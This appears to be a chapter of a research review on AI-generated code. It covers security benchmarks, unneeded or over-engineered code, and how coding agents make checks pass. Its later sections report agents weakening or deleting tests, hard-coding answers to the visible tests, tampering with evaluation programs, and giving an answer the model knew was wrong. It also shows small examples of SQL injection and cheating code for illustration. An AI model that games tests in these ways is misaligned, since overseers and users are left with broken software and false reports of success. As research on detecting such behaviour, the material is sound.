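The shop has two tests. One looks up a customer with two orders and expects both, and the other looks up an unknown address and expects an empty list. The function passes. But it pastes whatever the visitor types into a command to the database. If someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as an address, the command becomes

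```sql
SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The last condition is true for every row, so the visitor gets every customer's orders. Programmers call this SQL injection. The usual repair separates the data from the command:

```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE email = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (email,)).fetchall()
```

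The database now treats anything the visitor types as an address to look for, and finds no orders under this one. Both versions pass the shop's tests, so a reward based on those tests would score them equally. A security test would enter the odd string and require an empty list. An ordinary test might also catch the fault if it happened to use an address like `o'brien@example.com`, which crashes the first version.

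### Scoring function and security together

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave GitHub Copilot, then a new code-completion tool, programming tasks linked to high-risk security weaknesses. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The rate in everyday code was probably lower, because the researchers chose tasks where these weaknesses were a risk. That version of Copilot came out before it was common to reward models for passing tests, so those rewards can't be the only cause of insecure code.

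Many early studies didn't check whether the code worked, so even an empty program would have counted as secure. A reward for security alone can likewise teach a model to write no code, as a later section explains. Newer benchmarks run functional tests and security tests on the same program. If W is the share of programs that work and S is the share that work and are also secure, there are two ways to express the difference:

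gap = W − S

insecure share of working code = (W − S) / W

The gap between W, the share of code that works, and S, the share that both works and is secure, can stay the same while the insecure share of working code changes. If W rises from 60% to 90% and S from 30% to 60%, the gap stays at 30 points, but the insecure share of working code falls from a half to a third.

### What the benchmarks found

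In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had models write web backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. They combined 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to get 392 tasks, and security experts wrote attacks for each application. In the calculator application, for example, a solution that runs a visitor's formula as code could pass every arithmetic test and still let the visitor take over the server.

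Attacks succeeded on around half of the working programs from each of the 11 models tested. The best model produced code that was both working and secure 35% of the time. In Kadam's October 2026 tests, the three leading proprietary models reached 56–59%.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark that instead covers changes to existing Python projects. Each of its 186 tasks concerns a feature that a programmer wrote insecurely and somebody later repaired. Zhao and colleagues removed the feature from the old code and asked agents to write it again from a description that doesn't mention the flaw. The original version must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version must pass both.

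In the original experiments, the agent program SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet solved the most tasks, 57.0%. It solved only 11.8% of all tasks securely, so about 79% of its working solutions were insecure. One insecure solution checks passwords in Django. The secure version performs a fake check when an account has no usable password, so that every reply takes about the same time. The agent's version replied immediately in that case. Its answers were correct, but an attacker could time them to find out which usernames existed.

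More recent models solve more of these tasks, but every frontier model in Kadam's comparison still wrote, for 38% to 44% of all tasks, code that passed the functional tests but was insecure.

To build *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) traced known vulnerabilities to the commits in which programmers probably introduced them. They checked each commit by taking a program that triggers the flaw and running it on the versions before and after the commit. Filtering reduced 4,993 vulnerabilities to 105 tasks, all in C or C++ and all involving memory faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 46.7% of the tasks and solved 23.8% of them securely. The models tested are from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

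*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 450 tasks in seven programming languages, built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Six agents completed 74–91% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, wrote working, secure code on only 25.1%.

Results on other tests were much better. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5 produced working code 94.2% of the time on 48 tasks, and code that was both working and secure 86.7% of the time, so about 8% of its working code was insecure.

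The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. SusVibes contains only features that someone has already implemented insecurely, and Wu and colleagues favoured the most difficult cases from their main source of vulnerabilities. These benchmarks are good evidence that agents often fail on risky tasks. To estimate how much insecure code agents produce in ordinary work, researchers would also need to know how often such tasks come up.

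### Is security improving as fast as pass rates?

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive releases from each of seven model families, sampling each model 100 times on each of the 119 short tasks in CWEval. In every family, the newest release wrote code that both worked and was secure more often than the first release did, but none closed the gap between how often code worked and how often it was also secure. OpenAI's gap fell from about 30 points with GPT-4o to about 10 with GPT-5, and was 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

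Whether security has improved as fast as functional correctness depends on the benchmark and on the agent program that runs the model. The table includes figures from Endor Labs, a security company that runs an extended version of SusVibes and benefits commercially from concern about insecure code.

| Models compared | Benchmark | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
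| Gemini 1.5 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | CWEval | 69% → 94% | 38% → 66% | 44% → 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro, in SWE-agent | SusVibes | 18.3% → 37.1% | 6.5% → 12.9% | 64% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro, in OpenHands | SusVibes | 19.9% → 50.5% | 8.1% → 10.8% | 59% → 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Code | Endor Labs' version of SusVibes | 45.3% → 78.2% | 6.1% → 10.6% | 87% → 86% |

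In the first row, the gap hardly changes (from about 31 points to 28), but working code is clearly more likely to be secure. In the SusVibes rows, pass rates rise a lot, but working code becomes no more secure or even less secure. The last row also compares a mid-sized model with a larger one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a new generation.

As in METR's study, part of this could be because stronger models solve harder tasks, which may also have subtler security traps. To account for that, Zhao and colleagues compared models only on tasks that all of them had solved. On average across three agent programs, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks with any one agent program, so the difference amounts to only a few tasks.

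Endor Labs also found that scoring errors and cheating had inflated some results on its leaderboard. The gap between working and secure code remained after it corrected those results. In a later update, it reports that Claude Fable 5.1 leads on both measures.

In Kadam's data on thirteen current models, pass rates on programming contests correlated at 0.97 with BaxBench scores for code that both works and is secure. Because broken code also counts as a failure, those scores would rise with ability even if the share of insecure code never changed. Stronger models also had fewer security warnings per thousand lines, which is better evidence that their code is safer, although the warnings come from a static analyser.

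Progress is also uneven across types of weakness. Santos de Moura and colleagues found a task on which older models searched for a user's text literally, while the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated it as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. This makes the search more flexible, but it also lets an attacker stall the program by entering a short pattern that takes an enormous time to match.

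### Which faults remain?

Wu and colleagues found that agents wrote code that was both working and secure on 34% of tasks about memory safety and 24% of those about injection, but on under 1% of those about revealing private information. Checking that an index lies within a list is part of writing the function well, whereas deciding who may see which data requires a rule that the request often doesn't state.

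The repaired `find_orders` has the second kind of problem. It no longer returns the whole table, but anyone who knows a customer's email address can still see that customer's orders. To prevent this, the programmer has to realize that visitors must log in first.

Wu and colleagues suggest that training agents to pass tests may be one reason for this pattern, but they didn't test the idea. Their review of 120 failures also points to other causes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, which suggests they had learned it in pretraining.

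In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), every agent wrote less secure C and C++ code when the existing code was insecure than when it was secure. Agents that imitate existing code can therefore spread its vulnerabilities. All of these benchmarks provide less direct evidence against test-based rewards than the experiment by Yao and colleagues, in which training on tests made small models' database queries far less secure.

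### Detector warnings and demonstrated exploits

Researchers measure security in two main ways. A detector, usually a static analyser, flags code that resembles a known weakness. An exploit-based test attacks the running program and checks whether the attack succeeds.

A detector would correctly flag the first `find_orders`, but it might also flag a safe query that includes a column name from a fixed list, which visitors can't change. Testing with an exploit would avoid that false alarm, but an exploit that attacks only the email field would miss the same flaw in a search by order number.

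Vulnerability detectors often miss real flaws and flag harmless code. Kadam cites a test in which the analyser CodeQL found only 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java code. Chen and colleagues used the analyser Semgrep to look for new problems in agents' patches, then checked 120 flagged programs by hand. About 11% were vulnerable, 39% were risky under certain conditions and half were harmless. SecureVibeBench doesn't count a working patch as secure if it triggers a new warning, so false alarms lower its scores slightly. Patches rejected for this reason made up 4.9% of the total, and counting the harmless half as secure would add about 2.5 points to the average score.

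A successful exploit is much stronger evidence of a fault than a warning is. But a failed exploit doesn't prove the code is safe, so Vero and colleagues treat their security scores as upper bounds.

Security tests can also be badly designed. Wu and colleagues found that many of the tests they inherited checked the text of the source code, and that adding certain comments was sometimes enough to pass them. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program. Tests taken from a project's own fix can be too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified. Zhao and colleagues therefore reviewed their tests by hand, and Endor Labs later stopped counting some tasks it considered unfair.

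The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. Kadam retested 29 methods for making generated code more secure, comparing each with a baseline of generating several programs and keeping the one that scored best on automatic checks. Twenty-three methods led to fewer detector warnings than this baseline, but only six led to more code that both worked and was secure.

### Would people do better?

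None of these benchmarks tests a group of programmers on the same tasks, so they have no human baseline like the one in METR's study, where maintainers accepted 68% of human patches. SusVibes and SecureVibeBench include human code, but only from cases in which the programmer introduced a security flaw. The original programmers would therefore score zero, and any agent that avoids the flaw even once would beat them. Other programmers given the same request might also have avoided it.

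Chen and colleagues used Semgrep to partially compare the agents' patches with human ones. When they ignored warnings that the human patch had also triggered, the share of suspicious agent patches fell from 4.9% to 2.6%. Nearly half of the suspicious patches had therefore triggered only warnings that the human patch also triggered. But the comparison leaves out warnings that only the human patch triggered, so it can't show whether agents or humans write safer code overall.

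Kadam cites a user study by Perry and colleagues in which participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

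## Is the code longer or more elaborate than it needs to be?

The repaired `find_orders` is insecure because it lacks a login check. Developers also complain about the opposite problem, that models write code nobody needs. That complaint covers at least four faults, and a model can have one without the others.

### Four kinds of excess

Suppose the shop asks for a function that decides whether an order gets free delivery, which starts at 100 euros. One line of logic is enough:

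```python
def free_delivery(total):
    return total >= 100
```

Verbose code takes more lines than the logic needs:

```python
def free_delivery(total):
    if total >= 100:
        qualifies = True
    else:
        qualifies = False
    return qualifies
```

Over-engineered code adds abstractions and options that nobody asked for:

```python
class FreeDeliveryPolicy:
    def __init__(self, threshold=100, inclusive=True):
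        self.threshold = threshold
        self.inclusive = inclusive

    def applies_to(self, total):
        if self.inclusive:
            return total >= self.threshold
        return total > self.threshold

def free_delivery(total):
    return FreeDeliveryPolicy().applies_to(total)
```

Excessively defensive code guards against inputs that the function should never receive:

```python
def free_delivery(total):
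    if not isinstance(total, (int, float)):
        return False
    return total >= 100
```

Over-editing means changing code outside the request. An agent might write the one-line function correctly and then also rename the parameters of `shipping_cost`:

```diff
-def shipping_cost(weight, abroad):
+def shipping_cost(weight_kg, is_abroad):
```

All of these versions pass tests with orders of 99, 100 and 101 euros, but they cause different problems later. The verbose version just takes longer to read. The over-engineered version has a second rule, `inclusive=False`, that the next programmer has to understand even though nothing uses it. If the shop switches to `Decimal`, a Python number type that avoids rounding errors in prices, the defensive version stops applying free delivery to any order and raises no error. The renaming breaks any other code that calls `shipping_cost(3, abroad=True)`.

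### Over-editing in a single function

To measure over-editing, researchers need to know how small the edit could have been. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions, so that undoing the bugs was a known minimal repair. In one example, changing a single line fixes the function, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input validation and type conversion, and passed the same five tests. Among the models that fixed this bug in all five attempts, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

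The study's main measure is

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C),

where C is the buggy function, G the minimal repair and M the model's repair. The distance d is the number of tokens that differ, divided by the length of the longer version. If a function has 100 tokens and the minimal repair changes one, a model that changes 21 without altering the length has an excess of 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20. The average over 50 model settings was almost the same, at 0.195. The differences between models were large:

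| Model, with reasoning | Repairs that pass | Excess edit | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86% | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 0.44 | 3.8 |

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label the problems in 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, the worst 6% of the 8,195 passing repairs from five models. It found broad defensive checks or fallbacks in 64% of the 530 and a rewritten method of solving the task in 63%. About a third changed the function's outputs or side effects. Across all 8,195, it found added defensive code in about a quarter and no over-editing of any kind in just over half.

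Part of the excess may come from the request, "Fix and complete my function", because a model could take "complete" to mean that it should add things. When the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131.

The same instruction raised the share of passing repairs by 2.3 percentage points, probably because a rewrite has more chances to break something. A test-based reward might therefore slightly favour small edits on these tasks, which are a special case because each was built so that a tiny repair would work. Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward for correctness alone, and its passing repairs still had an average excess of 0.189. The comparison has no matching figure for the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether the training reduced or increased over-editing.

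### Larger patches, but mostly because of tests

In real codebases, nobody knows the minimal repair in advance, so Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, estimated it from finished patches. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. They did this for 7,660 successful patches from 18 models and for developers' own patches.

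On SWE-bench Verified, the answer to "are agents' patches bigger?" depends on which lines count:

| Lines counted | Agent's lines per developer's line (median model) |
|---|---|
| All | 2.33 |
| All except test files | 1.09 |
| Code only | 0.86 |

Most of the surplus is tests, and counting them may be unfair to the agents. The developers changed tests too, but SWE-bench stores those separately from the fix. If the researchers measured only the stored fix, they counted the agents' tests but not the developers'.

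On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and three, all Gemini Flash models, left significantly more. However, the tests don't check everything a good fix should do, so some "unneeded" blocks are useful. Goel and colleagues therefore tried a second standard, which also counts a block as needed if it makes the program behave more like the developer's version. By that standard, agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than developers, rather than 2.3 points better. The second standard favours developers, because their patches define it. The difference was not large by either standard.

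The method also misses two of the four faults, over-engineering and verbosity. If an agent adds `FreeDeliveryPolicy` in one place and calls it in another, undoing either block crashes the program, so both count as needed. The verbose version of `free_delivery` is a single block that the tests require, just like the one-line version, so it counts as needed too. The 11% therefore mainly measures over-editing and superfluous checks.

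Goel and colleagues had a model write extra inputs for most of the unneeded blocks, and 89% of the blocks they checked changed what the program did, for example by raising or hiding an error. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while constructing the fix and only 4% while exploring or reproducing the problem, so little of it was left over from debugging.

How much unneeded code a model leaves is only loosely connected to how many tasks it solves. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Claude left 0.34. Across all the models there was no clear correlation. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks that mostly add features, models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code (the correlation between the share of tasks solved and the share of code needed was −0.59).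 Pressure to pass tests could have taught models to cover every possibility, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell. The length biases in training described earlier could also explain the result.

### Why studies of length disagree

Comments are one reason line counts can be misleading. In the programs measured in *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026), OpenAI's o3 wrote about 34 comment lines per 100 lines of code on tasks of medium difficulty, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote almost none. With comments and blank lines included, 100 lines of code take up about 164 lines in o3's files and about 115 in DeepSeek-R1's. Counting every line would therefore make o3 look much more verbose even if the two models' logic were equally long.

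The comparison depends just as much on the human code. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) reports a user study in which programs written with a language model averaged 75 lines and those written without one averaged 46. The assisted programs also scored 10 points lower on the Maintainability Index. But they were significantly more likely to run, and unfinished programs are naturally shorter. The lower index also partly reflects the difference in length, because 65% more lines alone lower the score by about 8 points in the index's classic formula.

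However, one study that Kadam cites, mentioned in an earlier section, found that models' code was shorter than the reference solutions but more complicated. Kadam also cites SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs and end up with code 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 open-source projects. These results are compatible because a model can write a dense answer to a short exercise and still produce verbose code when it changes a program many times.

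The task and its instructions also limit code length. In SWE-CI, models changed fewer lines than people did, but they were told to make only necessary changes. Huang and colleagues found that in ordinary pull requests, agents and people added similar amounts of code, averaging 23.8 and 23.0 lines. Where code shrank, people removed more lines than agents did (25.5 versus 16.6), but the difference was not statistically significant. If agents delete less of the code they replace, a codebase can grow faster under them even when no single addition is unusually long.

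### Do models over-engineer?

Over-engineering has the weakest measurements of the four faults, because someone has to judge which abstractions a program will eventually need. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* reports a difference that may be an artefact of its analyser, which found about one unused abstraction in every Java solution by a model and none in the reference solutions. All four models scored between 1.03 and 1.06 for abstraction smells, which is suspiciously uniform. A likely explanation is that the analyser flagged each solution's main class because no other code called it, and that the reference solutions were packaged differently.

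A comparison of whole projects suggests the opposite problem, too little structure. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (2026) found that projects written entirely by models were simpler and had fewer code smells for their size, but sometimes left out concepts from the problem they were meant to represent. In the shop example, a model might pass weights and prices around as bare numbers, with no `Parcel` or `Order` class. This simpler code would score better on a complexity metric, even if the missing class made the next feature harder to add.

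The set-up around a model can also make its code more elaborate. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared ways of dividing short tasks among several copies of a model with different roles. Some of the set-ups with more planning and criticism produced code 50–130% more complex than leaner set-ups did, without passing more tests.

The clearest statement that models over-engineer comes from a developer. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for customers, warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to over-engineer, for instance with extra files, needless abstractions and options that nobody requested. It offers customers an instruction to paste into their prompts, with rules that come close to the four-way distinction above:

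- Don't add features or clean up code beyond the request.
- Don't add comments or type annotations to code that the task didn't change.
- Don't handle errors that can't happen, and validate only input from users or outside systems.
- Don't create helpers for one-time operations or design for hypothetical future needs.

A company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so the warning is good evidence that the behaviour occurs, though not of how often. However, Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest excess edits of all 50 settings in Zhu and colleagues' study. This result is compatible with the warning, because fixing a bug in a ten-line function gives a model little opportunity to create extra files or class hierarchies. A model's over-editing score is therefore a poor guide to whether it over-engineers.

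Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that even this later model may add steps nobody requested, and recommends stating the limits of narrow tasks explicitly. The prompt for *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a programming assistant, similarly tells the model to remove redundant abstractions and keep indirection to a minimum. Its designers say from experience that models tend to over-engineer, but give no measurement of this tendency.

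### When the extra code is worth having

Some of the code that makes agents' patches look too long is useful, such as tests that catch bugs. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code to see whether the tests that agents had added would catch them. The agents' tests caught 68%, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

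Code that seems unnecessary may be doing something that no available test checks. Goel and colleagues removed every block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests. Fewer than half of the removed blocks were unnecessary by their stricter standard, and 11% of the shortened patches no longer solved the task.

The location of a defensive check matters a great deal. Under Anthropic's rule about validating only outside input, the shop would check weights at the order form, where a customer can type "7,0", and `free_delivery` would use the total calculated by the shop's own code without checking it. A reviewer who knows that a careless partner company also calls `free_delivery` might reasonably want the check there too, as long as it raises an error instead of returning `False`.

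According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company used to instruct models in Claude Code, its programming agent, to write no comments by default, because older models' comments were often wrong. For newer models, it replaced that rule with an instruction to match the comment density, naming and style of the surrounding code. Whether a three-line comment is excessive may therefore depend on the project.

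People agree fairly well on which of two repairs of the same small bug is easier to review. In Zhu and colleagues' study, three experienced programmers judged 100 such pairs and were unanimous on 77. That agreement doesn't settle how much editing is too much, though. When one person checked 100 passing repairs with a large excess of edits, 79 contained clearly unnecessary edits, 17 were legitimate alternative fixes, and the checker couldn't decide about the other four.

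## When do models make checks pass without doing the task?

The defensive version of `free_delivery` returns `False` when the total has an unexpected type. That hides a problem, but the function still handles ordinary orders as the shop asked. A model can also write code that passes the shop's tests without doing the task, or change the tests until the code passes.

### From a hidden error to a deleted test

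Four habits matter here, and each departs further from the task than the one before:

- Suppressing an error: the program catches an error and carries on without reporting it.
- Returning a plausible default: the program replaces a missing result with a value that looks real.
- Special-casing: the program gives the right answer only for the tested inputs.
- Weakening or deleting a test: the model changes the check instead of the program.

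Suppose the shop starts to accept other currencies and gets its exchange rates from an online service:

```python
def price_in(currency, euros):
    try:
        rate = fetch_rate(currency)
    except Exception:
        rate = 1.0
    return round(euros * rate, 2)
```

The shop runs its tests on a machine without internet access, so they only check that 20 euros stay 20 euros. On that machine `fetch_rate` fails, the function falls back to a rate of 1, and the test passes. In production, the service might go down when a customer in Japan orders goods worth 20 euros. The shop would then charge 20 yen, which is little more than ten cents. No error appears, so the shop may not notice until it does its accounts.

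Special-casing is easier to recognize. This version of `shipping_cost` passes all six of the shop's original tests:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, abroad):
    known = {(1, False): 5, (3, False): 8, (20, False): 12,
             (1, True): 10, (3, True): 16, (20, True): 24}
    return known.get((weight, abroad), 5)
```

It looks a little like the table version, but its entries are the test inputs instead of the shop's weight bands. Few real parcels weigh exactly 1, 3 or 20 kg, so the shop would charge 5 euros for nearly every parcel, including a 15 kg parcel sent abroad that should cost 24 euros.

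For the last habit, recall the half-finished tariff edit, which charged 24 euros instead of 20 for a 7 kg parcel abroad. A test for that parcel would catch the mistake, unless the model rewrites the test:

```diff
-assert shipping_cost(7, True) == 20
+assert shipping_cost(7, True) > 0
```

The wrong price now passes, and so will most later mistakes in the same place.

A model can special-case only the inputs it can see or guess, and edit only the tests it can reach. The first two habits don't require any knowledge of the tests, so they can also help the model pass hidden tests.

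### Error suppression as a fault of its own

As an earlier section explained, a fallback never scores lower than a crash unless a test expects an error. Test machines add to this advantage because they often lack things the production system has, such as a network connection, a password or a full database. Code that ignores the resulting errors passes tests that it would fail if it stopped at them.

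An honest version of `price_in` passes the same test:

```python
def price_in(currency, euros):
    if currency == "EUR":
        return euros
    return round(euros * fetch_rate(currency), 2)
```

If the service goes down, this function raises an error, and the shop can refuse the sale or decide to use yesterday's rate. But both versions get the same test score, so training on that score won't teach a model that already writes the fallback to stop.

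Catching an error is sometimes right. If the mail server is down when a customer places an order, it makes sense to catch the error, record it, keep the order and send the confirmation later. A handler does harm when it also catches failures that nobody anticipated, or when it leaves no record and returns something that looks like a real result.

Earlier sections showed that models often write broad exception handlers and other defensive code. GitClear also reports a 47% rise in constructs that mask errors, though without a comparison group.

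This evidence describes the form of the code, not its effects. An analyser that flags every `except Exception` would flag both the currency fallback and a sensible handler for the mail server. A more direct method would be to cause failures, for example by cutting off the exchange-rate service, and check whether the program reports them. If developers included such checks in the hidden tests, training would reward the version of `price_in` that reports the failure.

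### How researchers detect shortcuts

| Method | What reveals a shortcut | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory tests | The code passes a test that conflicts with the written task | No honest solution can pass, so the situation is unusual |
| Held-out tests | The code passes the visible tests but fails others for the same requirements | Ordinary bugs look the same |
| Planted shortcuts | The agent opens a solution or test file that researchers left for it to find | Other shortcuts go unnoticed |
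| Review of the code and the agent's steps | A person or a language model recognizes the shortcut | The reviewer can be wrong |

*EvilGenie* (2025) compares several of these methods on programming-contest problems where it is easy to hard-code answers or edit the test files. A language model judge detected clear cases of these shortcuts very well, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code took explicit shortcuts.

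*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a shortcut in each command-line task by hiding the solution or the held-out tests there, and records whether the agent opens them. Every recorded case is real, but agents can also take shortcuts that the benchmark doesn't record, so its rates are lower bounds.

Reading a hidden solution is also a different kind of fault from the four habits, because it makes a benchmark score meaningless even though the copied code may be good.

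### When the tests contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing benchmarks in one of two ways so that no honest solution can pass. If the shop's description gives 8 euros as the price of a 3 kg parcel, a "one-off" change makes the test expect 9 instead. A "conflicting" change keeps the test for 8 and adds one for 9, so that no ordinary function can pass both.

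The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 make such changes to 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, they checked that neither the original human fix nor an empty patch would pass. Agents could read and edit the tests, and they could submit several times, with feedback on failures. In the main experiments, the researchers told them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test looked wrong. Any pass therefore meant the agent had broken an instruction, and Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate on these tasks the cheating rate.

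GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%, and the average over all eight models was 38%. More capable models generally had higher pass rates, although newer Claude models had lower rates than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rates were much lower on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

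The instructions made a large difference on the contest problems. With a short prompt to implement the function as specified and not modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both passed over 85% of the conflicting tasks. With the strict instructions, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The effect was much smaller on the SWE-bench tasks, where looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

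Other changes to the set-up also helped:

- Hiding the tests reduced the cheating rate to almost zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.
- Making the tests read-only prevented edits and kept most of the legitimate performance, but other shortcuts remained.
- Letting agents hand a faulty task to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

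The last result suggests that the agent took some of the shortcuts because it had no accepted way to give up. Repeated failure also seems to increase cheating. When agents could submit more than once, the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

The models also differed in how they passed. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which accounted for over 79% of their passes. OpenAI's models also special-cased inputs, recorded earlier calls so they could return different results for the same input, and changed how values are compared. In one Django task, the tests required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the code in a class that equals any string. If a programmer later writes `if error.code == "out_of_stock"`, the condition will be true for every error of that type.

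### Deliberate, mistaken or just cautious?

Two models with the same cheating rate of 50% may do very different amounts of damage. A model that edits a wrong test can leave correct code behind, whereas one that special-cases the test puts the wrong behaviour into the program. In one task, Zhong and colleagues had altered a scikit-learn test so that it wrongly required a class to differ from itself. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the condition in the test and explained in a comment that the two names being compared refer to the same class. This broke an explicit instruction, but the new condition was correct.

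In another task, the agent had to make Django's database connection use the new setting names `database` and `password` instead of the outdated `db` and `passwd`. The altered test required the outdated name to take precedence if both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and described it as backward compatibility, which is a common and legitimate reason to keep an old name working. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misread the task or invented a justification for a shortcut.

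On a conflicting version of the same task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clearly special-cased the test. Its code checked for the exact settings used in the test, counted the calls, and returned a different database name on the second one. A comment in the code named the test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a similar case outside programming. On a multiple-choice question, the model calculated 3,300, which wasn't one of the options. It guessed that the expected answer was 3,600 and presented that as its result. The model noted the mismatch in its written reasoning, so the wrong answer wasn't an arithmetic mistake. Anthropic found misleading answers at least this serious in under 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

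The currency fallback could come from ordinary caution, because human programmers write code like it too. To find out, researchers could give a model the same tasks with the tests visible and with the tests hidden. If it writes as many fallbacks either way, they are probably a matter of style. If it writes more when it can see a test that would otherwise crash, it is probably using them to pass.

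The shop loses the same amount of money in every case, but the remedy depends on the cause. A clearer task description helps prevent misunderstandings, and a project rule about error handling helps prevent excessive caution. Neither is likely to stop a model that can identify what the task requires but special-cases the tests anyway.

### Shortcuts in tasks that can be solved

Most tasks do have an honest solution, so the rates in ImpossibleBench don't show how often models take shortcuts in everyday work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied 30 solvable tasks that require whole programs, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agent sees a specification and a set of tests that mostly check one feature at a time. Held-out tests then combine the same features without adding any requirements. The measure is simply

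gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

The most extreme example came from Codex, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" only looked up each program in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. So selecting by test results can favour special-casing even without training.

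Deliberate exploits like this were rare. A far more common problem was features that worked separately but not together. In one database program, the code for grouping records couldn't use columns from two joined tables, so the program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

Ordinary bugs can produce a large gap between visible and held-out pass rates, though Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking". Suppose an agent keeps fixing its code until every visible test passes, and each feature then works on 90% of other inputs. If the failures are independent, a held-out test that needs three features would pass about 73% of the time, which leaves a 27-point gap without any intentional shortcut.

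The gap grew with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps. Making the visible tests more demanding cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, reports how often similar behaviour occurs during training. An automated review labelled attempts by one of the team's models, Qwen-Turbo, at tasks taken from real pull requests:

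| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |

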